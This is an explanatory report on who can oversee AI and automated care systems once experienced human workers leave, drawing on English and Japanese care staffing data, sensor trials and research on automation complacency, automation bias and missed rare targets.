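# Who oversees AI in sectors where human workers have fully withdrawn

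## What withdrawal is and which parts of oversight leave with the workers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an automated system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Regulators rely on it a good deal. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to catch the risks that technical safeguards do not remove. Such rules depend on people who know the work well enough to recognise when a machine has done it badly. These people have usually learned by doing the work themselves, and automation tends to reduce the number who do.

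Withdrawal is the point when nobody with practical experience of the work still does it in a given sector or place, whatever the cause. A care home can reach withdrawal while still employing a receptionist and a caretaker, if neither has ever washed a resident or given out medicines. A valley can also reach it in a country that trains thousands of nurses a year, if none of them works there.

Care for older people is the clearest case. Staff are scarce, inspectors publish a great deal about what they find, and many residents have dementia or are too frail to complain, so a mistake may go unnoticed if no staff member sees it. Full withdrawal is still rare in care and elsewhere, and most of the evidence comes from places where some workers remain or from other trades.

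A service is likely to approach withdrawal by degrees:

- Chronic vacancies: posts stay open for months and colleagues cover them. Experienced people are present but have less time to look.
- Thin cover: one worker looks after many residents, often alone at night, and nobody sees that worker's mistakes.
- Nobody on site: machines, remote staff and occasional visitors keep the service going. People who know the work exist, but somewhere else.
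- No living occupation: nobody practises the work any more, and the last people who did have retired or died.

A place can skip stages. A village with only one home-care provider may go from chronic vacancies to having no workers on site the day that provider closes.

### Three routes

Sometimes workers leave or grow old, too few replace them, and machines fill the gap. Japan is planning for this on a large scale. *Japan Targets 10 Million AI Robots by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) links that target to labour shortages across several sectors. Elsewhere the machines come first and displace people who would have stayed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an attitude behind much industrial automation of the time, in which designers saw operators as unreliable and inefficient and so tried to remove them from the system. Withdrawal can also follow a rule change, when a government lowers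 the staffing ratio (the legal minimum of care staff per resident) or lets local bodies set their own.

How the workers left affects what remains for oversight. Displaced workers can be hired back as supervisors or inspectors, at least for some years. If the workers aged out before the machines arrived, experienced carers may never have watched the new system and learned its faults. The effect of a change in the rules is harder to notice, because a service with very few staff can then pass any check that only counts them.

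### How far care has gone

No large care system yet runs without people. England's has chronic vacancies, though they are easing. Skills for Care, the charity that tracks the workforce, estimates that the vacancy rate in 2025/26 was 6.2%, or about 96,000 empty posts on any given day. That is the lowest rate since 2015/16 but still around three times that of the wider economy (Care Talk, *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade*). Filled posts rose by 1.4% to 1.59 million, and turnover fell to 23.6% (The Care Workers' Charity, *Progress on Paper, Fragile Foundations*).

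The recovery depended on recruits from abroad. British nationals filled 40,000 fewer posts than a year earlier and 130,000 fewer than in 2020/21. The government has since closed the visa route for new care workers, and direct recruitment from overseas has dropped from 105,000 people in 2023/24 to 30,000 in 2025/26. Skills for Care projects that the sector will need a further 410,000 posts by 2040. The national average also combines settings with different vacancy rates. *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25*, from the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), put vacancies at just under 5% in care homes and just over 10% in homecare. Homecare workers usually visit alone, so an unfilled shift can leave someone without a visit.

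Worker withdrawal has gone further in Japan. Its health ministry estimated in July 2024 that the country would need about 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022. Parts of the countryside have already lost their local care workforce. According to *介護の基準緩和* (2026), an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, the number of municipalities with no home-visit care provider remains high. A provider in a neighbouring town may still send someone.

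From 1 April 2027 an amended law will allow different rules for care in depopulated "specified areas", which prefectures will designate. 日本時事新聞's *過疎地の介護、市町村が委託する新事業に国の交付金* (2026) describes two arrangements. Under one, providers follow staffing standards that reflect local conditions and can choose a flat monthly fee. Under the other, a municipality with few providers can replace the ordinary insurance benefit with its own programme, commissioning home visits, bathing, day care or short stays. The municipality decides what the service includes and what to pay for it, and sets standards for staff, premises and operation in line with national guidance.

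The ministry's draft criteria of 9 November 2026 cover areas that already qualify for a remote-area supplement and areas with fewer than five people aged 75 or over per square kilometre, according to 日本時事新聞's *過疎地の介護「特定地域」基準案、75歳以上が1平方キロ5人未満など* (2026). A parallel scheme for disability services would cover areas with fewer than 50 inhabitants per square kilometre, or with a population under 8,000 that has shrunk by more than a tenth. Members of the advisory council did not object to that draft, but some said that securing service quality mattered most and asked for regular reviews of the criteria, according to 福祉新聞's *「特定地域」の範囲案示す* (2026).

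These rules could apply in much of the country. しんぶん赤旗's *日本の半数 介護外し危機* (2026) counts about 912 of Japan's 1,741 municipalities, in whole or in part, on the ministry's list of possible areas. In September, しんぶん赤旗's *介護保険外しの「特定地域」* (2026) put the number above 1,000. The newspaper opposes the law, and both figures count places that might qualify but may never be designated. A municipality that runs its own programme will itself set the standard, pay for the service and choose the provider, in the areas where experienced carers are hardest to find.

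### Oversight as four jobs

Oversight consists of four jobs: noticing an error, judging how serious it is and what to do about it, intervening, and answering for the outcome. Whoever answers for the outcome must explain what happened, put it right and bear any penalty. Oversight competence is the knowledge and skill a person needs to tell that a system's output is wrong and to act on it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a similar division in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They describe a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did. Their loop doesn't include answering, but they warn about arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Listing answering as a separate job makes such arrangements easier to spot.

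Definitions of oversight vary. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or while they happen, from oversight, which mostly works after the event or at the level of policy. In their terms, a carer who stops a resident swallowing the wrong tablet is exercising control, and an inspector who reads the medicine records a month later is providing oversight. The four jobs include both, since in an ordinary care home the same few people do much of each.

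Several parties could take on parts of this work once the carers have gone, but none is an obvious replacement for all of it.

| Candidate | Noticing | Judging | Intervening | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining supervisor | Whatever one person can watch | Good, if the supervisor has done the work | Directly, on site | Usually, with the employer |
| Remote staff | Only what sensors and records transmit | Depends on past practice | By instruction, or by sending someone | Through their employer |
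| Inspector | During visits and from records | Good, if the inspector knows the trade | Slowly, through orders and penalties | For the inspection, not the care |
| Recipient or family | Often early, if able and present | Knows the person, may not know the treatment | By complaining or calling for help | No |
| Another AI system | Continuously, within its data | By rules or learned patterns | Through alarms and connected devices | No, only its owner can |
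| Developer | Patterns across many sites | Software faults more than care | By changing or stopping the system | Possibly, by contract or law |

Several people normally share the work of oversight. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an operator who monitors single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer who watches how operators and developers communicate. They sort this work into layers: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of the whole system's performance, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties.

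The paper's own example from radiology suggests that developers and compliance officers cannot simply carry on with oversight when the practitioners leave. A radiologist spots false positives and false negatives in the output of a tool that reads brain scans, and overrides them. A clinical safety officer then looks for patterns in the errors, and a committee may restrict the tool to certain patients. If the radiologists go, the safety officer still has a dashboard but no longer has anyone to establish which diagnoses were wrong. Some later measurement, such as what happened to the patient, would have to establish that instead. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what actually happened.

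### One missed dose

Even in services with staff, people who use care told CQC that staffing pressures make care rushed or late, with medicine not given on time as one consequence. An invented but ordinary case shows what staff contribute when things go better. A woman in a care home takes tablets for Parkinson's disease several times a day, and one day she does not get her noon tablet.

With staff present, a carer brings lunch at half past twelve and finds the resident stiff and struggling with the spoon. The carer notices that something is wrong because she has seen the resident eat on most days for a year and knows that she is normally steady at this hour. The carer checks the medicine chart, sees that a tablet was missed and fetches the nurse, who has to judge whether a late tablet is safe so close to the next one. The nurse rings the pharmacist, gives the tablet and asks the carer to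 look in again in an hour. Afterwards the manager records the error, tells the family and changes the medicine round. If an inspector asks about the error, the manager has to answer.

If a dispensing machine replaces the staff, it releases the tablet into a cup at noon and logs the dose as dispensed. The woman reaches for the cup and the tablet rolls under the bed. The log is complete, so a remote operator or a second AI system that checks it will find nothing wrong. A motion sensor may register that she is moving less, but a nap, an infection or a bad night could also explain that. Her daughter phones in the evening, seven hours after the missed dose, and thinks she sounds slow. The daughter may be the first person to notice anything, and she does not know whether it matters.

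If the remote operator suspects a missed dose, the machine could release another tablet, but the woman would get a double dose if she had already taken the first. Somebody has to look under the bed to find out. The nearest person with permission to enter may be a technician or a neighbour, who can report a tablet on the floor but cannot say what to do next. When the family asks who was at fault, the home's operator, the machine's supplier and the monitoring contractor may each produce records showing that their part worked.

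The four jobs do not disappear together in this case. The machine can still intervene, though only by releasing a tablet, and several companies are available to answer, even if each points to another. Noticing and judging suffer most. Much of the carer's noticing was incidental to tasks such as bringing lunch. No job description lists it, so whoever replaces the task of carrying trays can easily leave it out of the specification. Gaube and colleagues hold that human oversight does not arise incidentally and needs explicit assignment, which is sensible advice for anyone designing oversight, although much of the noticing in care did arise incidentally.

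### The skills of the first supervisors

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, found something similar in industrial plants. Manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they watch to control the process, but may miss it in others. Her paper dealt mainly with process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Its central argument is that automating a process leaves the operator with a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do well.

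Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, and knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire that knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching alone conveys it poorly. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they are out of practice. Referring the problem to a supervisor does not help if the supervisor is out of practice too.

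The operator watching the machine must judge whether its decisions are acceptable, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

Her most important point for withdrawal concerns the skills of the people monitoring automated plants. In 1983 these monitors were former manual operators, and she reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. She had no measurements of a later generation, but evidence on how skills fade has accumulated since. She also assumed that an operator would remain. She thought there would always be substantial human involvement, partly because some tasks would not repay the cost of automating them and partly because the public would not accept high-risk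 systems without a human component. A care service with nobody on site goes beyond the situation she analysed.

Her sentence affects how the results of early trials should be read. If an automated care home opens with former carers at the remote desk, its safety record reflects both the machine and the carers' experience. The carers will recognise the signs of a missed tablet because they have seen them in person. Fifteen years later, the same desk, with the same software and procedures, may have staff who have never given anyone a tablet, and the original trial will be little guide to how well they can do the job. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training operators. Employers will also find that expense hardest to justify for these systems.

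## How errors in care are noticed, and how sensors are exchanged for staff

Care staff notice many problems by comparing a resident's condition with what is normal for that resident, which they learn by looking after the same people day after day. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches nursing home staff that they must know this baseline to assess a change, and that illness usually shows less clearly in older people than in younger ones. AHRQ also points out that nursing assistants see residents more often than anyone else does. Doctors are there for much less time.

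Staff often cannot explain how they know that something is wrong. *Recognising and responding to acute deterioration in care home residents*, a review of earlier research, found six studies in which staff said they noticed deterioration because they knew the residents. Some spoke of a "gut feeling". In one study, staff who had taken hospital-style training in the signs of deterioration still described a sense of knowing. Another review, *Clinical indicators of acute deterioration*, found that the early signs used in homes for older people are mostly subtle changes in demeanour, behaviour and functioning. Older people tend to under-report symptoms, according to *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* (Barker, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2025), so staff rely on informal observations, such as someone walking less than usual.

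### How well staff concern predicts illness

Some studies have tested these impressions against what happened next. For *Nursing assistants detect behavior changes in nursing home residents*, Boockvar, Brodie and Lachs (2000) asked 23 assistants in one nursing home to record changes in 74 residents over four weeks. Residents with a recorded change were 4.1 times as likely to become acutely ill within seven days as residents without one. On average, the assistants recorded signs of illness five days before those signs appeared in the chart.

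Huffman's *Tips from Other Journals* lists the five items on the final checklist: weakness, agitation, a complaint from the resident, a change in how much the resident ate, and whether the resident said hello or smiled. The last item depended on the individual, since a missing smile means little in someone who rarely smiles. The checklist had a sensitivity of 53%, so it missed nearly half of the acute illnesses. Its specificity was 93%, so it seldom raised a false alarm. An assistant's concern was therefore well worth following up, but a checklist with nothing marked was weak evidence that a resident was well.

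Tingström, Milberg and colleagues (2015), in *Nursing assistants*, studied infections in six Swedish nursing homes. Assistants filled in a form when they suspected an infection, and two physicians later judged each case from the records. Across 68 first episodes, the physicians found an infection in 51%, a possible infection in 23% and none in 25%. Signs that a resident was "not as usual", such as confusion or restlessness, did not predict infection. Apathy was present in 91% of cases with an infection and 88% of those without. Temperature, breathing symptoms and general signs of illness, such as shivering or pallor, were better indicators. Residents with an infection averaged 37.8°C, which many clinicians would not call a fever but was 1.6°C above their own baseline.

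The two results are compatible, because Boockvar and colleagues counted any acute illness and the Swedish team counted only infections. A change in behaviour can show that something is wrong without showing what it is, so although the assistants were good at noticing changes, someone else still had to judge what they meant. Software could easily compare a temperature with a resident's baseline, but it would have to observe each person much more closely to register a missing greeting.

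Experience also makes a difference, at least in hospitals. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), a study at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, nurses scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. Reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 77% of the 492 deteriorations that nurses had flagged. They confirmed 68% of those flagged by nurses in their first year and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses. Patients with a score of 3 or 4 had a 2.6% daily risk of transfer to intensive care, compared with a baseline of 0.15%. The nurses' worry may itself have caused some of these transfers, since a worried nurse calls a doctor, who may then order one.

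These nurses could also check vital signs, and the hospital had selected and trained them carefully. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses frequently describe worry before vital signs change. Most of its evidence was retrospective, however, and people may remember their worry better when the patient went on to deteriorate. None of these studies tested observers with no experience of care, the only observers a service would have after human workers withdraw.

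### From suspicion to action

A carer who suspects a problem has to tell somebody who can act on it, and this step can easily fail. Boockvar and colleagues observed that assistants often notice early signs of illness but do not methodically record them or tell medical staff. When assistants do tell them, nurses and physicians seem more interested in typical medical signs than in descriptions of changed behaviour, according to Tingström and colleagues. A spoken handover between shifts helps, because a carer can mention that a resident seemed quiet at breakfast without having to decide whether that belongs in the record.

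Some homes use short forms for the same purpose. Advanced practice nurses interviewed for *Financial and Work-flow Benefits of Reducing Avoidable Hospitalizations of Nursing Home Residents* said that assistants could fill in the Stop and Watch form and leave it on a desk without interrupting their work. In a British pilot trial that Barker and colleagues describe, five nursing homes completed only 16 of these forms, 11 of them in a single home. Barker and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of tools for recognising and managing deterioration. Staff often said that the tools gave them confidence and helped them talk to outside clinicians, but no study compared a tool with ordinary care, so it is unclear how much of a carer's informal watching a form can replace.

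Incident reports can reveal patterns that staff on a single shift would miss, if somebody reads them. CQC describes a care home, rated inadequate in 2025, where the reports showed that three-quarters of falls happened at night, but managers had not reviewed staffing levels. The home had not always referred safeguarding concerns to outside agencies, and one worker thought reporting them was the manager's responsibility.

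Whistleblowing is the last resort when a home ignores such concerns. It requires a worker who has seen the problem, recognises it as wrong and is willing to risk their job by reporting it. In an automated service, an engineer or remote operator might still report a software fault, but they would be much less likely to know that a resident had gone unwashed for a week.

### Residents and families as witnesses

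Residents experience every part of their own care, and they or their relatives can complain to the provider. In many countries they can then go to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints. Both routes need someone who can recognise, remember and describe poor care. Of the 68 residents in the Swedish infection study, 72% had dementia. Families can speak for them, but some residents have no relatives nearby, and visitors see only a small part of the week.

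Families and unpaid carers of people with dementia told CQC that communication with staff and managers could be poor, and that services relied on them too much to step in and speak up for the person. Without staff, this reliance would increase, and relatives would have no familiar carer to ask whether a change in the person was new.

A camera in the room can let relatives see more of a resident's care. *A New Era of Care* (2026), from the National Council on Aging, a US charity, describes a camera that detects falls and alerts relatives. Its maker says it is 99.5% accurate. The charity found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of AI tools for home care. It warns that monitoring tools can raise false alarms or miss subtle movements, and that some clients are uncomfortable with continuous observation. Consent is even harder to obtain when a resident has advanced dementia and cannot understand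 what the camera records. Relatives can recognise a fall or a slap on a recording, but they may not be able to tell whether a resident is swallowing safely.

Japan gives families a formal role in its dementia group homes, where small groups of people with dementia live together. Each home must hold regular meetings with residents, relatives, neighbours and outside experts, who assess how it is run, according to the health ministry's *認知症対応型共同生活介護（認知症グループホーム）* (2026). They can also carry out the home's required external evaluation in place of a specialist agency. The meetings involve people who know the residents, but few of them will be there at night.

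### Japan's rules for running with fewer carers

Japan's basic staffing ratio in homes for older people is one care or nursing worker for every three residents who need care, counted in full-time equivalents. In December 2021 the company SOMPO Care proposed to a government working group that homes using technology could maintain quality with fewer staff. The health ministry then ran trials. Since fiscal 2024, private care homes that meet certain conditions have been allowed 0.9 workers per three residents, or one worker for every 3.33.

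The Cabinet Office's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The home forms a committee on residents' safety, quality of care and staff workload. Its members must include staff from several occupations who actually provide the care.
2. The home puts a monitoring sensor in every room, gives every care worker an intercom or similar device, and adopts software or smartphones for care records. It must ask residents about the sensors beforehand and can switch them off for those who object.
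3. Managers divide the work differently, for example by giving some tasks to care assistants.
4. The home tries out the new arrangement for at least three months while keeping to the normal staffing ratio.
5. The committee compares data from before and after the change, and the home submits the data to the authority that licenses it.
6. The home can then reduce its staffing, but only to the level it reported as the result of the trial. It must report again at intervals, and any further reduction needs a new trial.

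The comparison in the fifth step has four parts. Care workers must spend a larger share of their time on residents' care, and total working hours, including overtime, must fall. Indicators such as resident satisfaction must not get worse, and neither must indicators of psychological strain on staff. Only the third part measures how residents fare. None of the four explicitly includes falls, medicine errors or hospital admissions, although the committee must also confirm that safety measures are in place.

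The safety duties require homes to give staff proper breaks and training, check the equipment regularly with its makers, and keep visiting residents who need someone to look in on them. Homes must also arrange emergency cover, mainly from staff who live nearby.

Keeping the normal staffing ratio during the trial protects residents while the equipment is new. However, the trial does not test care with fewer staff, so much of the evidence on whether the reduction was safe must come from the later reports.

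### What the staffing trials measured

The government trials behind this rule covered 17 homes. Twelve homes from one company took part for about five months in fiscal 2022, and five from three companies for about two months in fiscal 2023. The Cabinet Office paper gives the number of residents per worker in each.

| Home | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiscal 2022** | | |
| A | 2.66 | 3.25 |
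| B | 2.98 | 3.30 |
| C | 2.31 | 2.91 |
| D | 2.67 | 3.06 |
| E | 2.80 | 3.13 |
| F | 2.10 | 2.72 |
| G | 2.40 | 2.97 |
| H | 2.28 | 2.87 |
| I | 2.42 | 2.68 |
| J | 2.36 | 2.67 |
| K | 2.52 | 2.78 |
| L | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| All 12 homes | 2.49 | 2.88 |
| **Fiscal 2023** | | |
| M | 2.76 | 3.07 |
| N | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| O | 2.65 | 2.74 |
| P | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Q | 2.89 | 3.08 |
| All 5 homes | 2.73 | 2.86 |

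All 17 homes started with more staff than the law required. At the end, 11 still met the ordinary standard of three residents per worker, and the other six exceeded that ratio. The highest, 3.30 in home B, was slightly below the 3.33 that the rule now permits. The trials are therefore better evidence about moving from generous staffing to the legal minimum than about going below it. They were also short, at five months. Carers had got to know many of their residents under the old staffing levels, and that knowledge would still have been fresh at the end.

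In SOMPO Care's own trial, assistants took over serving and clearing meals, making beds and cleaning rooms so that trained carers could concentrate on direct care. One carer instead of two helped with baths that used special equipment. For some residents, an automatic device replaced the carer who had come to turn them every two hours. Messages on work devices replaced the daily handover and sticky notes. The company used the time it saved for extra work on quality, which may well have benefited residents. But trained carers also lost some routine chances to notice that something was wrong, and the four measures would not show what they missed as a result.

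### One night worker for two dementia units

Japan may next relax its rules on night staffing in dementia group homes. Each unit houses five to nine people and must have its own worker at night. The health ministry counted 14,233 of these homes in April 2025, with about 220,000 residents. Nearly two-thirds of the homes have two units.

The ministry relaxed the rule slightly in 2021, allowing two night workers to cover three units if all three were next to each other on the same floor. Its evaluation, *認知症グループホームの例外的な夜勤職員体制の取扱いの施行後の状況把握・検証* (2024), found that only three of the 324 three-unit homes that took part in its survey used the arrangement. Two of those three said staff helping in one unit found it hard to tell how residents in another were doing. Among homes that had not adopted it, 72.3% said they could not look after residents adequately with fewer night staff.

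The ministry also tested sensors with fewer night staff in 14 homes, 11 of which had two units. For five nights, one worker covered two units or two workers covered three, while the additional worker they would normally have had stayed on duty for emergencies. Of the staff who returned questionnaires, 63.8% said watching over residents had become harder, and 45.7% flatly rejected the statement that technology or other changes had solved the problems of covering a larger area. Some had to help residents from the other unit without knowing their usual condition, and found it stressful to receive alerts from two units at once.

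The test produced very little evidence from residents themselves. Of the 18 replies about how residents had experienced the nights, 17 came from relatives or other main carers and one came from a resident.

In the same evaluation, 68.1% of the 138 surveyed homes that had installed monitoring devices reported fewer accidents and near misses. The homes assessed this themselves and had not necessarily cut their staff. The result suggests that sensors can help when carers are nearby to respond.

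On 26 November 2026 the ministry proposed letting one night worker cover two units that are next to each other on the same floor, or otherwise laid out to operate as one. That worker could be alone with up to 18 people. 介護ニュースJoint's *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に 厚労省提案 安全確保など条件 審議会では反対意見も* (2026) lists the conditions. A home would need sprinklers or other legally required fire equipment, an agreement with other services or local residents for emergency help, and nursing support at night from its own nurses, a clinic or a visiting nurse service. It would also need sensors that detect people leaving their beds or moving about, and a system that sends the alerts to staff.

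Many members of the ministry's advisory council objected to the plan because they expected it to put safety and quality at risk, increase the workload and worsen working conditions. Some said that one worker could not cope if two residents needed urgent help at once, and would struggle to take a proper break with nobody to take over. The member representing people with dementia and their families opposed the plan outright. しんぶん赤旗 reported that witnesses at a parliamentary hearing in June had already warned against relaxing staffing standards too readily.

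Other council members supported the proposal. Some wanted the ministry to test the effects of sensors on safety and quality first, while homes kept to the existing standard. The ministry said it would continue the discussion. A further test would be more useful if it ran longer than five nights and recorded falls, hospital admissions and how long residents waited for help.

### Effects on productivity and staffing

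Japanese care homes have adopted devices that monitor residents far more widely than machines that lift them. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports on a survey of 8,955 care establishments in October 2025. Two-thirds of residential facilities (66.7%) used bed sensors every day, but only 9.1% used robotic aids for moving residents. Across all types of service, 1.0% used conversation robots. Subsidies do not explain the difference, since they cover up to 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing device and up to 300,000 yen for most others. So far, these homes have used technology much more to notice problems than to intervene, so a person still has to answer a bed alarm.

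It is unclear whether any of this saves labour. On 20 November 2026 a council that advises the finance ministry reported that surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and either productivity or wages. 福祉新聞 reports the suggested reason, which is that homes that cut staff after installing technology can lose supplementary payments tied to staffing levels, so they have an incentive to keep their staff. The council wants to reduce those supplements and loosen their conditions, and eventually to pay providers more for results, such as residents who need less care or return home.

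If that explanation is right, the payments have helped to keep experienced carers working alongside the sensors. Ending the payments might raise measured productivity, but homes would lose people who can tell when a sensor has missed something. The government's own statistics also encourage homes to give up carers for higher measured productivity. The Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard* tracks the staffing ratio as one sign of productivity gains, but the ratio doesn't distinguish a home that needs fewer carers from one that has failed to recruit them.

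Earlier evidence suggests that robots can help homes keep staff. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2017 survey responses from about 860 Japanese nursing homes, using differences in robot subsidies between prefectures to isolate the effect of robots. Homes with robots had less difficulty retaining staff and employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. This counts against the idea that automation in care must drive workers out, but the data are nine years old and predate the change in staffing rules. Workers on flexible contracts may also take longer to learn what is normal for each resident if they work fewer or less regular shifts.

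### Safeguards that need staff

Several of Japan's safeguards depend on the carers whose numbers they help to reduce. The committee needs members who provide care. Emergency cover relies mainly on staff who live nearby, and some residents still need a person to visit their rooms. The government's report on the new rule also calls for interviews with staff after staffing is cut, to check that managers took their views into account.

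These safeguards can work in a home with one carer for every 3.33 residents, but they would weaken if later rules allowed repeated cuts. Each new trial would compare the home only with its already reduced staffing, and fewer committee members would remember how carers had worked before the sensors arrived. Staff might also hesitate to report problems if they expected the home to close without the staffing cut.

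Remote areas would have problems sooner. The proposal for dementia homes assumes that neighbours, other services or visiting nurses can help at night, but the depopulated areas where Japan plans to relax its rules may have few of these. A home with no carers could not staff the committee, even if it installed every required device and recorded no overtime.

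## Why a remaining supervisor stops noticing errors

A care provider that automates most of its work could keep one experienced carer to watch the machines. That carer may know how to spot a missed tablet and still overlook one, because people tend to check a machine less carefully once it has worked well for a while.

Three effects contribute to a supervisor's failure to notice errors. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, because it usually works. Automation bias means relying on the system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. The rare-target effect is a tendency to miss things that seldom appear, even when no machine is involved. All three can contribute to a single missed error, but researchers measure them differently, and no single remedy works for all three. Most participants in the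 experiments were students or doctors, and none of the experiments took place in a care home.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people using a simple flight simulator did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any fault the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of faults, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the alternating one.

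*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes a version with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the automated routine caught either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). People whose routine alternated between these levels were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose routine stayed at one level continued to catch few. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment to simulate a complete breakdown, the second group improved but still caught fewer faults than the first.

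The researchers were surprised that it made no difference whether the constant routine was good or poor. They had expected people to form an early view of how well the machine worked and to stop questioning it if the machine's behaviour never changed. Most care software would resemble the constant routine, since it is likely to behave the same way for months between updates.

In the 1993 paper, participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so complacency in these experiments depended on having other work to do. This is limited reassurance, because an employer who keeps only one person will probably want that person to do other work as well, and a 30-minute session is poor evidence about a whole night shift.

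### Following the machine's advice or its silence

The American psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in the 1990s and divided the resulting errors into two kinds. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, a supervisor may not notice that a resident never took a tablet because the dispensing machine logged it as given. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A supervisor would make this error by releasing a second tablet on the software's advice when a camera shows the resident swallowing the first.

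*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights with 100 events that required a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

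However, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, because the aid was right on the other 88. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A supervisor can apparently underestimate a system and still rely on it from one moment to the next. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

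Researchers who study AI advice sometimes use a stricter measure of automation bias, counting only the cases in which a person first reached the right answer and then changed it after seeing a wrong output from the system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes this measure, which separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes. It requires people to judge each case themselves first, which a supervisor watching a stream of finished decisions may never do.

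### Errors that seldom appear

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for a target in a series of images and varied how often it appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

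In some of these misses, people may have seen the target but pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, half of whom could press a key to correct their previous answer. Those who could correct their answers missed 10% of the rarest targets, compared with 31% for those who couldn't. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, and many seem to have noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this explained errors in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

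Radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread these cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

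The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argued that motivation was unlikely to explain the result, since readers should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to demand stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see, which is usually sensible but is a drawback when their job is to find it.

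Even rarer targets may be harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Experiments with current AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that automation bias also affects AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It says the strength and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

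*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions shown to one group, while the other group saw error-free suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, it does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. Models newer than GPT-4o should make fewer errors, but doctors will then have less practice at spotting them.

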